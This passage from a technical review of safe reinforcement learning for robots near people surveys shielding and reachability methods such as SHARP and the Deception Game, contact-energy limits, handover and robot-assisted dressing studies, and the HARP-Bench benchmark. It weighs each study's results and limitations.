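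Here g(x) is the current safety margin, which in this example is the gap, and it is negative after a violation. The robot's action is u_R, the person's is u_H, and x′ is the state that follows. The person's action comes second in the formula, so she can respond to the robot's. Bansal and colleagues explain that this order need not mean the other party really reacts, since one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst one.

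The solution also provides a fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest guaranteed margin. Thumm and Althoff's shield can only brake along its planned path, but this fallback can also dodge or retreat, so it can often wait longer before intervening.

The drawback is the amount of computation, as with a shield's winning region. With 100 values per variable, the cart's two variables give 10,000 combinations, but 18 variables give 10³⁶.

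### SHARP: a plan that includes the shield

SHARP (shielding-aware robust planning) uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for its shield and does not use RL. In its main example, a car overtakes another on a two-lane road. Four numbers describe the state: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and each car's position across the road. A failure occurs if the cars come within 5.5 metres lengthwise and 2 metres sideways of each other, or if the automated car leaves the road. The shield blocks an action if any response by the other driver could take the cars out of the safe set at the next step.

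Most planners do not account for the shield. They choose an efficient route, the shield overrides part of it, and the car makes an unplanned, inefficient emergency manoeuvre. SHARP predicts these interventions and includes the resulting loss of efficiency when it compares routes.

#### Guessing what the driver wants

To predict interventions, the car has to estimate what the other driver will do. SHARP uses a standard model of a "noisily rational" person, who usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of an action u is proportional to

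exp(−β Q_θ(u))

where θ is the driver's intention, such as keeping to the left or right lane, and Q_θ(u) is the cost of the action to someone with that intention. The number β describes how consistently the driver picks the cheapest action. Suppose holding the lane costs the driver 1 and drifting costs 2. With β = 2, the driver holds the lane 88 per cent of the time, but with β = 0.1 the choice is almost a coin toss.

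The car updates its estimates of θ and β by Bayes' rule after every observation. If both lanes seem equally likely at first, and a driver who wants the right lane is four times as likely to drift right as one who wants the left, then one drift to the right raises the probability of the right lane from 50 to 80 per cent. A second raises it to 94 per cent. The model also allows the driver's intention to change.

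#### What an intervention costs

Suppose pulling out now costs the car 2 points and waiting behind the other driver costs 3. An emergency manoeuvre would add 20 points, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the driver will trigger one by drifting across. Pulling out then has an expected cost of

2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4

so the car should wait. A planner unaware of the shield compares 2 with 3 and pulls out. The shield prevents a collision either way, so SHARP's advantage is in efficiency and comfort.

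Thumm, Pelat and Althoff struggled to find an intervention penalty that was neither too small nor too large. SHARP instead bases the penalty on how undesirable the manoeuvre itself is, weighted by how likely it is. SHARP also accounts for information the car will gain. For example, waiting a second may be worthwhile because the driver's next movement will show which lane is about to be free.

An exact solution would have to consider far too many combinations of actions and beliefs. SHARP instead builds a tree of possible futures with up to 70 points and favours branches that differ, because different interventions tend to produce different journeys. Each plan took an average of 60 milliseconds on a laptop. The planner uses a simplified version of the shield. The full shield still checks every action before the car carries it out, so an error in the plan can waste time but does not remove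 the protection.

#### Fifty recorded drivers

Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in two simulated settings, overtaking and an intersection, each with 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They compared it with two planners that used the same shield and the same predictions of the driver. One relied on the shield alone for safety, and the other added a tuned penalty for getting too close.

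The team reports that SHARP improved driving performance by at least 16 per cent on average over a state-of-the-art planner that did not account for the shield. In the overtaking test, it also triggered fewer shield interventions than the planner with the proximity penalty. In one run, the car correctly predicted that the driver would move to the right, stayed behind in the left lane without triggering the shield, and overtook once there was room.

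The recorded drivers could not react to the automated car, because they had driven those routes before it existed. Another 50 runs used a simulated driver who followed a standard car-following rule, with a one-second reaction time and random lane changes. SHARP still did better than the planner with the penalty, although its model assumes that the driver ignores the car. Unexpected reactions lower the estimate of β, so the car becomes less sure of its predictions. Hu and colleagues list two limitations: the missing reactions and the assumption that the car observes everything accurately.

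### The Deception Game: safety with a changing belief

SHARP avoids some interventions but leaves the shield as strict as before. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the safety calculation itself. Its main example is a car approaching someone crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. In the model, a pedestrian crosses at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. A worst-case shield has to allow for 8 metres of movement in the next second, even if the person is clearly walking.

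The car assigns a probability to each possibility, and these probabilities together are its *belief*. The safety calculation ignores any possibility whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.2. Suppose the car gives "pedestrian" 0.6 and "Segway" 0.4, then detects a movement that is three times as likely from a pedestrian. The probability of a Segway falls to 0.18, and the calculation no longer allows for a speed of 8 metres per second. If later movements raise that probability above 0.2, the calculation allows for the higher speed again.

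This is safe only if a person never takes an action that fits only possibilities the car has set aside, an assumption Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*. A Segway rider could violate it by moving slowly enough to pass for a pedestrian and then suddenly accelerating.

The method makes the belief b part of the state. With z standing for the physical state x and the belief b together, and leaving out the paper's extra term for reaching a goal, the equation becomes

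V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U(z) of V(z′) }

U(z) contains the actions the person could take according to the current belief. Since z′ includes the next belief, the calculation accounts for how soon the car would detect a change and whether it could still respond in time. Only dropping unlikely possibilities at each step does not account for this.

The "deception" comes from the simulated person, who may act ambiguously to keep the car uncertain. In one run, she alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider for more than four seconds. The car then turned left, and she moved to block it in a way that only a pedestrian could. Since a pedestrian could not get back quickly enough, the car turned right and passed in front of her.

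#### RL against an opponent

Unlike SHARP, the Deception Game uses RL in all but its smallest test, because adding beliefs makes the state too large for a grid. The state in the main example has 18 variables: seven physical variables, two probabilities for the type of person, and nine for where she is going. Hu and colleagues train two policies against each other. The car's policy learns to avoid failures and reach its goal, and the person's policy learns to prevent this. During training, the simulator allows the person only actions that satisfy the inference hypothesis.

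The method also trains safety critics to approximate V, but these learn from an opponent that searches for the car's weaknesses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds with these approximations.

The smallest test had five variables, so the team could solve it on a grid. They compared the Deception Game with three other policies in 1,000 simulated trials. An optimistic policy guarded only against the most likely type of person. A contingency policy guarded against every type above the threshold but did not plan for changes in its belief. A worst-case policy guarded against everything. When the person kept to the inference hypothesis, the optimistic policy failed in 11 per cent of trials and the contingency policy in 3.1 per cent. The Deception Game and the worst-case policy never failed, but the Deception Game was faster, taking 4.7 seconds on average compared with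 6.3. When the person could break the hypothesis, the Deception Game failed in 3.3 per cent of trials and the worst-case policy still never did.

The table shows results from the 18-variable test, in which all the policies came from RL. Each cell gives the share of 1,000 trials that ended in failure, meaning a collision or leaving the road. The figure in brackets also includes trials that timed out after 10 seconds.

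| Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Worst case | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, keeps to the inference hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Deceptive, may break the hypothesis | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Hostile, but ignores the car's belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
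| Walks to a goal, with some randomness | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The Deception Game did far better than any alternative in the last row, which is closest to an ordinary pedestrian. It was also much better at finishing its journeys than the worst-case policy, which often stopped and waited. But the method is much less safe when its central assumption is wrong, as it is in the second row. There it failed in more than a third of trials, over four times as often as the worst-case policy.

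The policy in the worst-case column is a weak baseline. It had no failures on the grid, but after RL training it failed even against the person walking to a goal, so some of the Deception Game's advantage may come from being compared with a badly trained policy.

A third test, with 200 variables, used a large neural network to predict the path of an oncoming car. Hu and colleagues found that small changes in the other car's driving could quickly change the predictions. A planner that only replanned with the latest prediction failed every test against a hostile driver. When the other car repeated a recorded human journey, that planner, the worst-case policy and the Deception Game all succeeded. The team studied only one intersection, so these runs are demonstrations and can't be used to estimate failure rates.

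#### When the belief is wrong

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measures how much of the danger comes from mistaken beliefs. In 20,000 new simulated trials with a deceptive pedestrian, the safety filter failed 438 times. The car's inference was wrong in only 475 trials, but the filter failed in 338 of those (71 per cent). When the inference was right, the filter failed in about 0.5 per cent of trials.

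Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference is likely to go wrong. It rejects nearly 5 per cent of starts, and for those the car must use a more cautious filter or hand control to a human driver. Among the starts it accepted, there were 107 failures in another 20,000 trials. From these counts, Hu certifies a safety rate of at least 99.21 per cent, up from 97.34 per cent without the classifier, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong.

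The certificate applies to one simulated opponent with a fixed policy, so it describes averages, as a cost limit does. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures than this opponent, but did not test the system with real people. Up to 8 encounters in 1,000 could still end in a failure, which would be a poor rate for a robot that meets people all day.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) takes a related approach, using a filter that adjusts the safety margin at every step to the uncertainty in a learned model of human movement. The model was trained only on pedestrian data, and the evaluation again used simulated environments.

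### Letting RL choose the next task

A robot arm that shares a table with a person can often avoid them by working somewhere else. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (Liu, de Winter and colleagues, 2025), a person and an arm pick up blocks from the same table and drop them into a bin. An RL policy decides where the arm works by choosing its next block, and a conventional motion planner gets the arm there without hitting the person.

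The motion planner, re-RRT*, finds a path by trying random movements and connecting those that are free of obstacles. It keeps checking the next part of the path and looks for a new path only when an arm is in the way. A check takes 25 millionths of a second, but finding a new path takes much longer. In the team's tests, constant replanning led to longer paths and more failures.

The policy receives three maps of the table, each divided into 10 by 10 squares. They show the remaining blocks, the person's left arm and her right arm. The policy chooses a point on the table, and the robot goes for the nearest block. The reward is

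r = α₀ [block delivered] − α₁ [chosen point occupied] − α₂ c − α₃ d

where c is the number of times the motion planner had to find a new path, d is the distance from the chosen point to the block, and the α values are fixed weights. SHARP predicts interruptions from a model of the person, whereas this robot learns from experience where they tend to happen. Exploration is also less dangerous here, because a bad choice by the policy usually costs only time.

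In training, the simulated arms appeared at random positions around a centre that changed each episode. Liu and colleagues compared the RL policy with picking blocks at random, picking them in a fixed order, and picking any block that was free at the time. In 20 runs per strategy, the RL policy had the fewest failed attempts and needed the fewest new paths. It also performed well when the arms moved at random over the whole table, a change that made the fixed order perform worse.

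The team then used the policy on a real Franka Panda arm, with a stereo camera to track a person's arms. The robot picked 6 of 12 blocks and changed its picking order as the person moved around the table. The paper reports no collision or failure rates for this demonstration.

The safety of this system depends on its motion planner, re-RRT*, which checks the path only against the current position of the person's arms. A sudden reach could therefore cause a collision, however sensibly the policy chooses its blocks. Thumm and Althoff's shield, by contrast, allows for a hand that moves at up to 2 metres per second while the robot stops. Engineers could put such a shield underneath the motion planner, and the policy might then learn to avoid the places where the shield intervenes.

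### When the person adapts as well

The simulated arms in Liu and colleagues' training do not respond to the robot. A human coworker might leave the far side of the table to the robot once she notices that it tends to work there. Her movements would then differ from those the policy learned from, partly because of the policy's own behaviour.

A person's adaptation to a robot can also make the robot less safe. Suppose a worker reaches across an arm's path on 1 pass in 100, and the arm's filter ignores any possibility with a probability below 5 per cent. After a month with an arm that always stops for her, she reaches across on 1 pass in 25. Even if the robot learns this new rate perfectly, the filter still ignores the possibility because 4 per cent is below the threshold. Its assumption that she won't reach across is now wrong four times as often.

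A worst-case limit on hand speed would still protect her, although the arm would stop more often. Methods that use probabilities are more vulnerable to changes in how people behave. Hu's certificate assumes that the filter does not cause such changes, and Hu notes that this may not hold when the robot's actions strongly influence people. The opponent in the Deception Game reacts to the car from moment to moment, but its policy is fixed after training, so the tests do not include someone who develops new habits.

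In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings, preferences or corrections help determine the reward. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for studies of this method that measure how the robot and the person adapt to each other. They screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and found only 20 that used real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Half were pilot studies with fewer than 25 people. Only one of the 20 measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt.

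Feedback can mislead a robot. Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment in which 44 people sorted objects while a humanoid robot carried crates. Participants rated whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group could give a rating at any time, and the other had to give one when prompted, after every third crate delivered to a conveyor belt.

The prompted group gave about nine ratings per person, compared with five in the other group. Of the prompted ratings, 93 per cent were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the others. The unprompted ratings agreed much better with how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a task, which may have encouraged approval. A robot trained on the prompted ratings could learn to treat a distance as comfortable when it made people uneasy.

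The robot in this experiment followed a fixed navigation program and did not learn from the ratings. The experiment therefore shows how the timing of a question changes people's answers, but not how people would change their behaviour around a robot that was learning from them.

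## Tasks that require touch: handover contact and robot-assisted dressing

A robot that picks a screw out of someone's open palm will often touch the palm, and one that pulls a sleeve up someone's arm presses cloth against the skin as far as the shoulder. A penalty for every touch, or a shield that always stops the robot before contact, could keep either robot from doing its task.

Engineers therefore have to limit how hard the robot touches, with what, and where. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes limits on the size of a force, how fast it rises and its impulse (the force added up over time), with separate limits for fragile areas. Pressure also matters. A force of 10 newtons spread over a square centimetre is like a firm press with a thumb, but the same force through a screw tip of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure.

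Zhang and colleagues also point out that positions alone are not enough to judge safety once a robot touches something. Suppose a robot underestimates the height of a palm by 2 centimetres while the hand is resting on a table. If the contact has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a rigid arm that moves all the way to its target presses with 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 newtons. An *impedance controller* makes the arm behave like a spring. With an arm stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the same error produces less than 10 newtons.

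### How much energy a touch may carry

A spring-like arm limits the force of a slow push, but the first impact depends mostly on the arm's kinetic energy:

E = ½mv²

For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, this gives

- at 0.25 metres per second: ½ × 3 × 0.25² ≈ 0.094 joules
- at 1 metre per second: ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 joules

A robot moving four times as fast has sixteen times the kinetic energy. Whether a person can tolerate the impact depends on the body part, the shape of the object that hits it, and whether the body part can move away. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) compiled limits that account for all three factors in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. The table gives some of these limits in joules.

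| Body part | Blunt robot part | Edge, body part free to move | Edge, body part clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

At 0.25 metres per second, the 3-kilogram arm's energy is below every limit for blunt contact, though only just below the limit for the face. If the arm traps a hand against a table with an edge, its energy is almost five times the limit. At 1 metre per second, a blunt part of the arm is just within the limit for the chest, but has three times the permitted energy for a hand and nearly fourteen times that for a face. At 5 millimetres per second, the speed Human-Robot Gym's shield permits during contact, the energy is about 1/500 of the strictest limit in the table.

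The limits for blunt contact come from the draft of the 2025 ISO standard and are in line with studies of when people begin to feel pain. Most of the limits for sharp contact come from experiments on skin damage, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the animal dew claws in those experiments. This difference in evidence probably explains why, oddly, their full list allows a wedge to hit a freely moving hand with 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt object. A contact within the wedge limit might not break the skin but could still hurt.

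### A shield that allows some contact

Thumm and colleagues built these limits into SARA shield, a successor to the shield that stops an arm before anyone can touch it. If the robot and the person could touch before the arm stops, the new shield calculates whether the robot could clamp a body part and compares the arm's energy with the limit for that type of contact. The arm continues if its energy is low enough and otherwise follows its failsafe trajectory.

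A hand can get trapped between the arm and a table only if the hand can reach the table, the gap between arm and table is small enough to hold it, and some part of the arm is moving towards the table. If the shield can rule out any of these conditions, it applies the looser limits for free contact. It makes a similar check for gaps between two parts of the robot. If two hands might lie on top of each other, it treats them as one thicker body part with the stricter of their limits.

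To measure how much time this saves, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. It then simulated a moving arm among the recorded people. With SARA shield, the arm covered 92.6 per cent of the distance along its path that it would have covered without a shield, compared with 59.2 per cent with the earlier shield. When the new shield treated every contact as possible clamping, the figure was 82.3 per cent, so distinguishing the two types of contact accounts for about a third of the gain. A real arm working beside a person gave similar results, with 93.7 per cent for SARA shield and 55.9 per cent for the earlier one.

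The collision tests used instruments in place of people. The arm hit a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, five times for each of four shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm hit a pendulum with a mass between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, and the energy measured from the swing never exceeded the shield's limit. The arm followed preset movements in all these experiments. The shield also works with a learned policy, but the tests did not measure how well a policy would learn with the shield active.

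The energy check assumes that the person does not move into a harmful contact. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, moving at 1.6 metres per second, has 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, more than the limit for a blunt blow to the hand. Someone who reaches quickly for a tool could therefore hurt herself on an arm moving slowly enough to pass the shield's check. The shield also covers only the initial impact. To limit the pressing that follows, the team added a force sensor and a reaction that takes effect within 100 milliseconds.

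*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the same calculation to a learned robot system in a factory. The robot's peak energy was 0.295 joules, below the limit for a hand. The assessment leaves out the head because the robot works below a height of 1.2 metres, but a worker who bends down for a dropped part could put her face within its reach. To meet the limit for the face, the robot would have to slow from 70 to about 43 per cent of its nominal speed near people. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so this would reduce the peak to 0.295 × (43/70)² ≈ 0.11 joules.

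### ContactRL: taking a screw from an open hand

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, used RL to train a small arm to take objects from a person's palm. The policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and it chooses the gripper's next small movement. The reward includes a bonus of 500 points for reaching the object and a term for the contact force F, in newtons. The paper gives separate formulas for forces above and below the limit of 50 newtons, but both simplify to

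50 − F

The final version counts this term twice. Leaving out the smaller terms for distance and smooth motion, a contact therefore earns

500 + 2(50 − F) = 600 − 2F

The robot earns 580 points for a gentle touch of 10 newtons and 480 for one of 60 newtons, which is above the 50-newton limit. The total reaches zero only at 300 newtons. Training therefore favours gentler contact, but there is no extra penalty for crossing the limit, and the robot still gains far more from a rough grasp than from no grasp.

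The force term nevertheless had a large effect in simulation. Without it, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52 per cent of episodes. A single-weight version reduced this to 13 per cent, and the final version, which also rewards smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand, reduced it to 0.2 per cent. Mulkana and colleagues compared this version with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic.

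| Method | Success | Mean force on hand | Force above 50 N | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 9.9 N | 0.20% | 0.50 s |
| CPO | 33.33% | 6.1 N | 2.41% | 0.35 s |
| Lagrangian | 55.60% | 14.8 N | 0.20% | 1.08 s |

CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations, so a few of its contacts were very hard despite the low average. ContactRL was clearly better at completing the task, but the team chose its reward after testing five versions, and the paper describes no similar tuning of the other methods. The violation rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of one violation for ContactRL and seven for CPO in 1,000 episodes. The simulated hand was a flat, half-kilogram plate without fingers or soft skin.

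#### An energy limit for the real arm

Random variation in the policy's actions could still cause hard contacts, so the team added a shield before using the real robot. It is a control barrier function based on kinetic energy:

h = 0.30 − ½mv²

With the team's value of 0.93 kilograms for m, h is positive below a speed of about 0.80 metres per second. If the policy outputs a faster movement, the shield reduces the speed and keeps the direction. The shield does not need the hand's position.

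Mulkana and colleagues say that this energy limit keeps the force below 50 newtons, but this is true only if the contact is soft enough. If a hand rests on a table and absorbs all the energy E like a spring of stiffness K, the peak force is √(2KE). At 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the stiffness is below about 4,200 newtons per metre. At 10,000 newtons per metre, the force would be 77 newtons.

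The effective mass matters just as much. Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the contact point of their larger arm. If the true value for ContactRL's arm were 3 kilograms, the arm would carry almost 1 joule of kinetic energy at the permitted speed, more than three times its energy budget.

#### Handovers with twelve people

The physical test had twelve healthy participants. Each held out five objects three times in each of two hand positions, for a total of 360 handovers. The wrist sensor never measured more than 10 newtons perpendicular to the palm. In 95 per cent of handovers the peak was below 7 newtons, and the most common value was about 1 newton. A cylinder and a screw led to the highest forces and a cube to the lowest.

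These are good results for a robot that touches real hands, and the measured forces were well below the limit. The results do not show how much RL contributed to the low forces, because the team always used the shield and did not test another policy on the real arm. The sample size is also unclear, because the degrees of freedom in the statistical analysis match eight participants, not twelve.

The paper also gives no success rate for the real trials, so it is unclear how often the robot completed a handover without help. In 30 separate reaching tests, the gripper ended within a centimetre of its target only half the time, and its average vertical error was 4.2 centimetres. The team had told participants to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly so that the robot could pick up the object. According to the paper, this did not affect the force measurements, but moving a hand to help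 the robot could well make contact gentler. Someone with a tremor or a weak arm may be unable to do this.

### Dressing real people

Robot-assisted dressing provides some of the best evidence on RL with real participants. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, trained a robot to pull one sleeve onto a person's arm. The robot starts with the garment in its gripper. A depth camera supplies a *point cloud*, which is a set of points in space. A program labels each point as arm, garment or gripper, and the policy then outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper.

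In simulation, the policy earned reward for the length of arm that the sleeve covered. Progress along the upper arm counted five times as much as progress along the forearm, to encourage the robot to turn at the elbow. The policy lost reward for pulling too hard, bringing the gripper too close to the person, or letting the garment drift away from the arm. One policy could not learn every arm position, so the team trained 27 policies on narrower ranges of positions and trained a single policy to imitate them.

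The human study had 17 participants aged 19 to 29, five garments and 510 trials, 425 of them with the combined policy. With that policy, the garment covered 86 per cent of the arm's length on average. A sleeve stuck at the elbow already covers about half the arm, so Wang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted a trial as successful only if the garment covered a marker four-fifths of the way up the upper arm. By this measure, the policy succeeded in 57 per cent of trials.

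The same policy had succeeded in all 50 trials on a manikin. The manikin held a single, fairly easy pose, which explains part of the difference, but the policy also succeeded less often on people who held a similar pose. The researchers suggest that some participants' arms were unlike those in training, and that people moved without noticing. In some failed trials, the gripper moved up and down without making progress. In others, the cloth caught on the arm because the participant moved, the gripper was too high, or the gripper turned too early at the elbow.

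#### Predicting the force of the next pull

Camera images often do not show that a sleeve has caught. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a network that predicts the force one step ahead from the point cloud, recent force readings and a proposed action. The system samples many actions, discards those with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons, and takes the one the dressing policy rates highest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest predicted force, as SQRL does with its estimates of risk.

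The network learned from 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. Sun and colleagues then tested it on ten others, aged 19 to 36, in 240 trials with two garments. A third of the trials used the new method. Participants kept their arms still, and a trial ended if the force exceeded 15 newtons. The garment covered 81 per cent of the arm with the new method, compared with 71 per cent with the policy without force prediction. Avoiding high forces helped the robot dress people because it prevented movements that would have tightened a caught sleeve.

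The average force above the threshold was 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 for the two comparison methods. This average includes all the steps with no excess, so it is a poor guide to the hardest pull. In a trial of 60 steps, a single pull of 10.7 newtons would produce the same figure. Some forces exceeded the threshold, partly because of prediction errors and partly because, in 4 per cent of steps, no sampled action passed the check.

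Sun and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian form of safe RL, but only in simulation. It kept forces fairly low but covered only 52 per cent of the arm, compared with 74 per cent for their own method. It also needed 8,278 training attempts in a second simulator that stood in for the real world. At 50 seconds per attempt, the same training on real arms would take 115 hours.

#### When the arm moves

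People may move while being dressed, for example to scratch their heads, and many who need help with dressing cannot hold up an arm for a minute. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed for such movement by taking a policy trained in simulation and continuing its training on real data. The simulation-trained policy first dressed eight people who moved their arms, in 192 trials. The team then used *offline RL*, which improves a policy from recordings without trying new actions during training. The finished policy uses force readings to choose its movements, rather than only to reject bad ones.

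This is a sensible way to use RL for tasks that involve touching people, since nobody is exposed to an untrained robot's random movements, but it requires a first policy that is already safe enough to try on people. The recordings also need a reward, which a simulator would normally calculate. The team trained a reward model on comparisons of camera images and added a penalty for high force. A vision-language model judged some of the comparisons, and the others were based on the assumption that later images show more progress.

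In the final study, 12 participants aged 21 to 39 made six prescribed arm movements and one of their own. The new policy covered 85 per cent of the arm over 168 trials. In 48 matched trials, it also covered more of the arm than Sun and colleagues' method and received better ratings for comfort and force. A simulation with moving arms suggests that this is because predicting the next force helps little if the arm has moved by then. In the simulation, coverage of the upper arm was 37 per cent with filtering by predicted force, 36 per cent without it and 64 per cent with the new policy.

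| Study | Participants | All trials | Garments | Arm | Arm covered by new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 17, aged 19–29 | 510 | 5 | Still | 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | 10, aged 19–36 | 240 | 2 | Still | 81% |
| Hao and colleagues | 12, aged 21–39 | 264 | 2 | Moving | 85% |

The garments and arm positions differed, so the last column is not a ranking. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) tested a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement through a series of small corrections. Its participants also moved their arms without a script, and the policy did better than the alternatives on dressing progress, tolerance of movement and comfort.

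### Cloth, skin and pain

Simulated garments stretch more and slide more easily than real ones. A simulated robot can therefore pull a sleeve past an elbow with a movement that would jam a real cardigan, and it earns reward for doing so. Wang and colleagues penalised forces above 1,000 simulator units. They chose this value because the cloth began to pass through the arm at that point, and it does not correspond to any number of newtons. The same simulator became unstable when the arm moved, so Hao and colleagues had to collect their arm-movement data from people.

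The real robots measured force at the gripper's end of the cloth, so their readings gave the total pull on the garment but not where it pressed on the body. A pull of 5 newtons could be spread along the whole forearm or concentrated on a thumb bent back inside the cuff. In both studies with force sensing, the robots estimated the force from their joint torques, which makes the readings noisy. In Hao and colleagues' system, each step took about a second, so the policy could not respond to a sudden snag faster than that, although an impedance controller made the arm yield in the meantime.

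The acceptable force is uncertain too. Sun and colleagues derived their threshold of 5.4 newtons from earlier successful trials and thought it would be comfortable. Their participants gave both force and comfort a median rating of 6 out of 7. But the same force could hurt someone with an inflamed shoulder or fragile skin, and a person with reduced sensation might not notice an injury. All three studies that reported participants' ages let participants stop a trial, but this protects only people who can recognise a problem and say so in time.

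Nobody in those three evaluations was older than 39. Even these participants got tired from holding up an arm for repeated trials, which limited how many comparisons the researchers could make. Running many trials also cannot make up for having few participants, because researchers can learn little from the same 12 people about how the robot would behave with anyone else.

Sun and colleagues expect their force model to work for older people if it is trained on data from them. In their study, the model's average error was nearly eight times as large for new participants as for those in its training data, though still below 0.05 newtons. Collecting data from older people would require a robot to put sleeves on them hundreds of times before it had learned how much force their arms can take.

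## Testing current robot policies around active people: HARP-Bench

The dressing robots had a fixed job, because the sleeve had to go up the arm however the arm moved. At a shared table, a person can change the robot's job, for instance by packing an item the robot was about to pack. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation how well robot policies handle such changes.

HARP-Bench tested policies that had learned by imitation rather than RL. In imitation learning, training adjusts a policy until its actions match recorded demonstrations. The policies also ran without a shield, unlike the agents that Thumm and colleagues trained in Human-Robot Gym. HARP-Bench therefore measures what tasks with people present require of a robot, but it does not test safe RL.

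### Four ways a person can change the task

The benchmark has 37 tasks, each with an animated person who is active while the robot works. Zhou and colleagues group the tasks by what her activity means for the robot:

- **Cueing (7 tasks):** She shows the robot what to do. For example, she carries a plate towards a microwave, and the robot has to open the door.
- **Contribution (10 tasks):** She does part of the work, such as putting one shoe in a box, and the robot has to do the rest.
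- **Interruption (10 tasks):** She picks up an object that the robot needs, inspects it and puts it back. The robot has to wait and then carry on from the object's new position.
- **Co-presence (10 tasks):** She does unrelated work nearby, and the robot's goal stays the same.

Contribution, interruption and co-presence use the same ten jobs, so the researchers can compare how a robot handles each job under these three kinds of human activity.

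The person's movements come from libraries of recorded human motion, and her appearance varies across 46 models. An interruption can start when the gripper nears the object she will pick up, so she reaches for it at an awkward moment. After that she follows her script. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that scripted people do not continuously adapt to a robot or show the full variety of human intentions and movements.

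### Two experts with different information

To check that the tasks were feasible, Zhou and colleagues programmed two expert controllers. Both know the exact positions of the objects and use the same task steps, grasps and motion planner. The *full-state expert* also knows where the person's body is, when her activity starts and ends, and what the robot should do next as a result. The *no-intent expert* has none of this extra information. Each controller ran 100 episodes per task, for a total of 3,700.

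The full-state expert succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes and never hit the person. The no-intent expert succeeded in 48 per cent and hit her in 30 per cent. When she interrupted, it succeeded in only 3 of 1,000 episodes.

The full-state expert knows both where the person is and what her activity means, so the overall figures do not show which kind of knowledge matters more. The co-presence tasks, in which she does unrelated work, offer some evidence. The no-intent expert had no information about her position, but it failed in only 28 of 1,000 episodes of these tasks. So at most 28 of its roughly 1,100 collisions can have happened there, and at least 97 per cent happened in tasks where her activity affected the robot's own job.

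Misunderstanding a person can therefore cause collisions as well as failed tasks. If the robot does not know that a person is about to pick up a bowl, it may reach for the same bowl at the same time. The study did not include a third expert that knew the person's position but not their intention, so it does not show how many of these collisions ordinary obstacle avoidance could prevent.

### How the learned policies did

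The learned policies work from camera images, so they have to find the objects themselves. ACT (action chunking with transformers) and Diffusion Policy each predict a short sequence of actions at a time. π0 and SmolVLA are vision-language-action models, and π0 had already been trained on a very large amount of robot data. For HARP-Bench, the training set contained 300 scripted demonstrations of each task.

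The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its task without hitting the person.

| Human activity | Full-state expert | No-intent expert | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 99 | 38 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Contribution | 99 | 54 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Interruption | 100 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Co-presence | 98 | 97 | 18 | 13 | 31 | 9 |
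| All tasks | 99 | 48 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 6 |

π0 did best overall, with 19 per cent. Its results for stacking bowls show how much the person's activity can matter. It succeeded in 93 per cent of episodes when she worked on something else nearby, in 32 per cent when she picked up one of the bowls to inspect it, and in 2 per cent when she stacked one of them herself. The full-state expert succeeded every time in all three versions.

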